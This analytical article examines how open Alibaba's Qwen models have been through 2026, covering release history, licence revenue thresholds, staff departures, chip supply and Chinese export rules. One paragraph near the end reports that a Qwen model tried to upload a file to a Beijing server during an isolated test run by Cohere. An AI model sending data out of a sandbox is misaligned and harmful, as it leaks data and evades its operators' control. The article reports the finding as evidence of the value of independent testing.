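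That leaves a gap of a year or more in which Alibaba may be unable to buy enough foreign chips and T-Head may not yet make enough to replace them. Analysts at the Japanese bank Mizuho expect the rule to delay the growth of Alibaba's cloud business without changing the case for investing in the company. They also think scarcity could support prices and margins. Their view is reasonable if T-Head keeps to its schedule, but factories may be unable to make its chips in large numbers even after it has designed them.

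A shortage of chips would reduce capital expenditure, so Alibaba's cash flow might improve for a while even as its prospects worsened. The shortage would also weaken the link between free models and cloud sales. A company in Europe can download Qwen and run it on its own servers whether or not Alibaba gets a licence for the chips, so Alibaba could keep gaining users abroad while having too few servers there to sell them cloud services.

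## How open Alibaba's models have remained

Alibaba has kept releasing small and medium-sized models since it praised openness in January 2026, but it has let people download its newest top model only once, with Qwen3.8-Max in August. That model's licence requires large companies that resell access to negotiate with Alibaba first. The next flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out on 16 November as a paid service only.

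The South China Morning Post described Alibaba's strategy in January as a "commitment" to open-source models. In its own statement, Alibaba reviewed 2025 but set no rule about which future models it would release openly. Its strongest model at the time, Qwen3-Max, had been closed since its launch in September 2025, and Alibaba promoted it in the statement alongside the open ones.

### What a download includes

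When Alibaba opens a model, it publishes the weights, files describing the model's design, instructions for running it and test scores. It does not publish the training data. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's training data, training methods and knowledge cutoff date as undisclosed. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026) points out that even the training chart Alibaba published for Qwen4-Max gives progress only as a percentage, which does not show how much text the company used.

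In *A Shifting AI Policy Landscape*, the law firm Baker McKenzie compares open weights to a finished cake that others can decorate, and full open source to the recipe. Qwen's users get open weights, so they can train a model further on their own documents, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check whether the training data included copyrighted books or benchmark questions.

The free, downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Max can also do less than the paid service. According to Qwen's model card, it accepts only text, while the paid service also accepts images. Users cannot switch off its step-by-step reasoning, which makes simple requests slower and more expensive. By default, it handles about 262,000 tokens at a time, compared with a million for the paid service, though users can extend its limit to about a million. The downloadable weights of the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B include all of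 that model's features.

### Releases from April 2025 to November 2026

In the table, "delayed" means that Alibaba sold access before it published the weights, and "restricted" means that the licence limits some commercial uses.

| Date | Model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Qwen3, up to 235 billion parameters | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next, 80 billion | Open |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Closed |
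| January 2026 | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Closed |
| February and March 2026 | Qwen3.5, 0.8 to 397 billion | Open |
| About 1 April 2026 | Qwen3.5-Omni and Qwen3.6-Plus | Closed |
| April 2026 | Qwen3.6, 27 and 35 billion | Open |
| By August 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Closed |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion | Delayed and restricted |
| 14 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | Open |
| 26 August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash, 125 billion | Open |
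| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max, 2.4 trillion | Closed |

Most of the dates for open models come from Qwen's release log on GitHub, which has no entry for any Qwen3.7 model. Alibaba sells access to Qwen3.7-Max by the token on its QwenCloud site, which describes the model as the largest and most capable of its series. Qwen3-Max-Thinking came out two weeks after the January statement, and Lahiri (2026), in *Alibaba Unleashes Its Most Powerful AI Yet*, called it Alibaba's most advanced model to date. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash under the name Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, as a preview of the Qwen4 design, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen to open-source Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, previewing Qwen4 architecture* (2026).

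Alibaba has kept every Max model closed since the line began in January 2025, except Qwen3.8-Max. Jordamøn (2026) traces the pattern back only to Qwen3-Max in September 2025. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts Qwen4-Max with "earlier Qwen flagships" in its summary, but Qwen3.8-Max is the only earlier Max model that fits the contrast. Anyone could download Alibaba's newest Max model for 96 days, from 12 August until Qwen4-Max replaced Qwen3.8-Max on 16 November.

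Alibaba has also closed some kinds of model that it used to release openly. Qwen3.5-Omni was closed, although the previous Omni model was open. Jordamøn found in April that newer versions of Alibaba's image and video models were available on Civitai, a commercial site, but not on Hugging Face. These closures affect developers more than closing a flagship does. Hardly any developers could have run a Max model themselves, but Alibaba's first Wan video generator was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

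### From Apache 2.0 to a revenue limit

Most open Qwen models use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets even large rival cloud companies sell access to them without paying Alibaba. But Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 under Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which requires permission for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users. Alibaba therefore placed conditions on a large open model well before Qwen3.8-Max.

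Other Chinese developers have tightened their licences too. Moonshot requires products based on Kimi K2.5 to display the model's name if they have more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, according to BestHub, a site for software developers. MiniMax is stricter, allowing free use for personal projects, research and non-profit work. BestHub connects the change to cloud companies selling cheap coding subscriptions based on open models. It names Alibaba Cloud as one of them, and Alibaba was earning money from rivals' free models before it restricted rivals' commercial use of its own.

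The Qwen3.8-Max licence requires users to name the model at the same thresholds as Kimi K2.5's licence. Any business that sells model-as-a-service or an "AI work assistant" also needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 consecutive months. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reports that the licence exempts internal use, certain single-purpose tools and tools that are not for work. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) adds that the licence has no geographic limits. The licence defines model-as-a-service broadly, as letting others run or fine-tune the model while the provider keeps control of the inputs or parameters.

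| Who uses the model | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| A bank, for its own staff | Free | Free |
| A start-up with $10 million of revenue, selling access | Free | Free |
| A cloud company with $1 billion of revenue, selling access | Free | Needs a separate agreement |
| A game with 150 million monthly players | Free | Free, but has to name the model |

The last row assumes that the game counts as a tool that is not for work.

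eWeek concludes that any truly successful enterprise will eventually have to pay, but the exemption for internal use makes that too strong. A bank with billions in revenue could run Qwen3.8-Max for all its employees without paying Alibaba anything, if it had the servers. The licence is aimed at companies that compete with Alibaba's own model services.

eWeek and Forkast describe the licence's $50 million threshold as a business's total revenue, while *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as revenue from services built on the model. If total revenue counts, Amazon would need Alibaba's permission before selling any access to the model, but if only revenue from those services counts, it could build a sizeable business before it had to negotiate.

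According to The Next Web, Alibaba has said it wants to charge the heaviest users of its open models. Chinese coverage described the terms as revenue sharing. The published thresholds determine which companies have to negotiate, but no percentage has been reported. Alibaba could ask for a share of sales, a fixed fee or something else, and offer different terms to different companies.

### How the licence changes the case for free models

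The weak point in Joe Tsai's case for free models was that other clouds could sell Qwen too. The Qwen3.8-Max licence lets Alibaba earn money from those clouds or keep them from offering the model. Alibaba would have had less reason to depart from Apache 2.0 if it had been confident that cloud sales alone would cover the model's cost.

Alibaba could earn as much by charging a rival a fee as by winning its customers. Suppose a rival sells access to Qwen3.8-Max for $100 million a year. If all those customers moved to Alibaba, it would make a profit of $14.5 million at the cloud division's latest margin, the same as it would get from a fee of 14.5% of the rival's sales. If only 36% would have chosen Alibaba, in line with its share of the Chinese cloud market, a fee of 5.2% would be enough. Alibaba would also need no servers to collect the fee, which is a considerable advantage while chips are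 scarce.

The drawback is that a rival cloud can promote another open model instead. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* argues that few teams can run a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, so most users would benefit from its release through the lower prices that come from competition among hosting companies. A licence that discourages the largest hosts reduces that benefit and some of the popularity Alibaba wanted from opening the model.

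The new terms do not affect older models. Amazon can keep selling the Qwen3 models it added in 2025, and the small models that make up most Qwen downloads are still largely licensed under Apache 2.0. The fee could therefore add to cloud revenue only from the few companies able to sell a very large model at scale.

Investors seem to have liked the release. Forkast reports that Alibaba's shares rose 7% in Hong Kong and 4.5% in New York. Investors could have been responding to the free weights, the prospect of fees or a better model.

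### Why open one flagship and close the next?

Competition gave Alibaba a strong reason to open Qwen3.8-Max. While Alibaba kept its best models closed, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) took turns having the best open model. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, Qwen3.7-Max scored 47, while Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone could download from July, scored 60. Customers had little reason to pay for a closed model that was clearly worse than a free one. Alibaba began selling Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 58, on 3 August. Zhang reported that day that the company had promised to publish the weights the following week, and it did so on 12 August. Two days later Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which scored 60, the same as Kimi K3.

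People still paid to use Qwen3.8-Max after Alibaba opened it. Liu Dayiheng, who now leads the Qwen language models, said at Alibaba's cloud conference on 22 September that revenue from users had grown 8.5-fold compared with the previous generation, and token use 12-fold, according to the business newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款*. Revenue per token must therefore have fallen by more than a quarter. This is the best available evidence that Alibaba can publish a flagship's weights and still sell access to it. It is not conclusive, because Qwen3.8-Max was also a much better model than its predecessor and might have earned even more if it had stayed closed.

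Less than two months later, Alibaba released Qwen4-Max without its weights. 박 reports that the launch post did not mention opening the model, whereas in August Alibaba had announced on the first day of sales what it planned to do with the weights. Alibaba could still publish Qwen4-Max's weights later.

One possible explanation is that Alibaba now has a model good enough to charge for. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max needs fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max for the same work, and that the average cost of a task on an internal test fell from $4.43 to $1.67. But if companies open their models when they are behind and close them when they are ahead, Alibaba closed this one fairly early, because it is not a clear leader. It came first on only four of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Moonshot ahead on the rest. Stan reports that it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0,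 while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2.

The cost of training probably matters too. Alibaba says the design it tested in Qwen3.8-Flash cuts training costs by nearly 90%, according to IT168's *阿里公布全模态模型新进展，Qwen4和下代视频模型均在训练中* (2026). Cheaper training makes it easier to keep giving away models of that size. But Alibaba plans for its future flagships, the Qwen4.5 and Qwen5 series, to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026). A model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 20 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter. Almost nobody except cloud companies could run it, so publishing its weights would mostly help Alibaba's competitors.

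When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, it said it had removed training data that would make the model better at cyberattacks. According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. This finding could make Alibaba more cautious about releasing weights. It also shows why openness is valuable to customers, since Cohere could run the test on its own machines.

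### Departures from the Qwen team

Lin Junyang, the engineer most closely associated with open Qwen models, resigned on 3 March 2026, the day after Alibaba released the small Qwen3.5 models. Lin had joined Alibaba in 2019 and led the Qwen project from 2022, according to Caixin's *Alibaba’s AI Model Chief Resigns* (2026). Lin announced the resignation on X early the next morning, writing "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen", as Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) quotes it.

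Yu Bowen, who ran post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant), left on the same day as Lin, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead*. Hui Binyuan, the head of Qwen's coding models, had left for Meta in January. Zhou Chang, an earlier technical head, had moved to ByteDance in 2024.

Accounts of why Qwen's lead left suggest a conflict over how Alibaba organised and used the team. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* pointed to a reorganisation, fights over resources and pressure to make money. In Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says*, an unnamed insider blamed Alibaba's practice of having several teams compete on the same project. The pressure to make money is the most relevant to openness, because a team judged on sales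 has less reason to give its work away.

Eddie Wu addressed the Qwen staff at an emergency meeting on 4 March. The next day, he wrote in an internal email that Alibaba would "continue to adhere to its open-source model strategy", according to Yicai Global.

The releases since then do not show a clear change of policy. Alibaba launched three closed models within three days about a month after Lin left, but it released two open Qwen3.6 models later in April and in August opened a Max model for the first time. Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed while Lin was in charge, so the policy of charging for the best models predates the departures.

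The departures did not visibly slow the work either. One investor had predicted that Qwen could fall behind by six months to a year if the group left, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. Qwen3.6 came out six weeks after Lin resigned, when much of the work may already have been done, but Qwen3.8-Max followed in five months and Qwen4-Max in eight.

### What Beijing might allow

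Alibaba may not be free to decide how open its best models are. In early summer 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on three unnamed sources. The talks covered closed and open models, and two of the sources said any limits might apply only to future models.

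Reuters could not learn how the limits would work, but pointed to a proposal that Chinese legal experts had discussed in May. Under that proposal, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice. More advanced technology would go through a security review, and developers could not release the most sensitive models publicly, or could do so only within China.

On 16 October the government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. They cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets a customer's software use a model on the developer's servers (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). Under these rules, Alibaba could sell a German company API access to Qwen4-Max but might need approval before letting the company download the model.

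The draft does not rule out open release. An account linked to Chinese state television said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). That suggests a permission system more than a ban, at least for the models those companies registered.

Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max a month after the draft rules, with a paid API and no weights, and promised to open only smaller models. This is consistent with Alibaba expecting the rules to take effect, but the timing is weak evidence that Beijing influenced the decision, because Alibaba had done the same with nearly every earlier Max model, before there were any such rules.

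The proposed controls would favour paid access, which Alibaba wants to sell, over free downloads, which have made Qwen popular with foreign developers. But the American chip rule of November makes it harder for Alibaba to run servers outside China. If both sets of controls were strictly enforced, Alibaba could struggle to offer foreign customers its best models in either form. European governments would also have less reason to accept Tsai's argument that open models let them control their own AI, since China could decide which new models they received.

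### Alibaba's promises and its critics

Alibaba has promised to release small and medium-sized Qwen4 models one after another, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*. It had not announced their sizes or release dates at the launch, and 박 found no Qwen4 weights on Hugging Face the next day. The promise is credible because Alibaba has released smaller open models in every recent generation except Qwen3.7 and needs them to keep developers using Qwen.

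Critics see these models mainly as a way to find customers. eWeek compares the Apache licence to the top of a sales funnel, because developers who build products on Qwen3.8-27B and need something stronger have to turn to the paid service or the restricted model. Forkast calls the Max licence "a calculated exercise in platform capture". This view is close to what Tsai has said since 2024 about using free models to sell cloud computing. Criticism of the word "open" is fairer, because Alibaba applies it to the whole Qwen family although the terms differ widely between models.

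The Apache licence grants perpetual and irrevocable permissions to anyone who follows its terms, so Alibaba cannot start charging for a copy of Qwen3.5 that a company has already built into its products. But Alibaba does not have to release a successor on the same terms, or at all.
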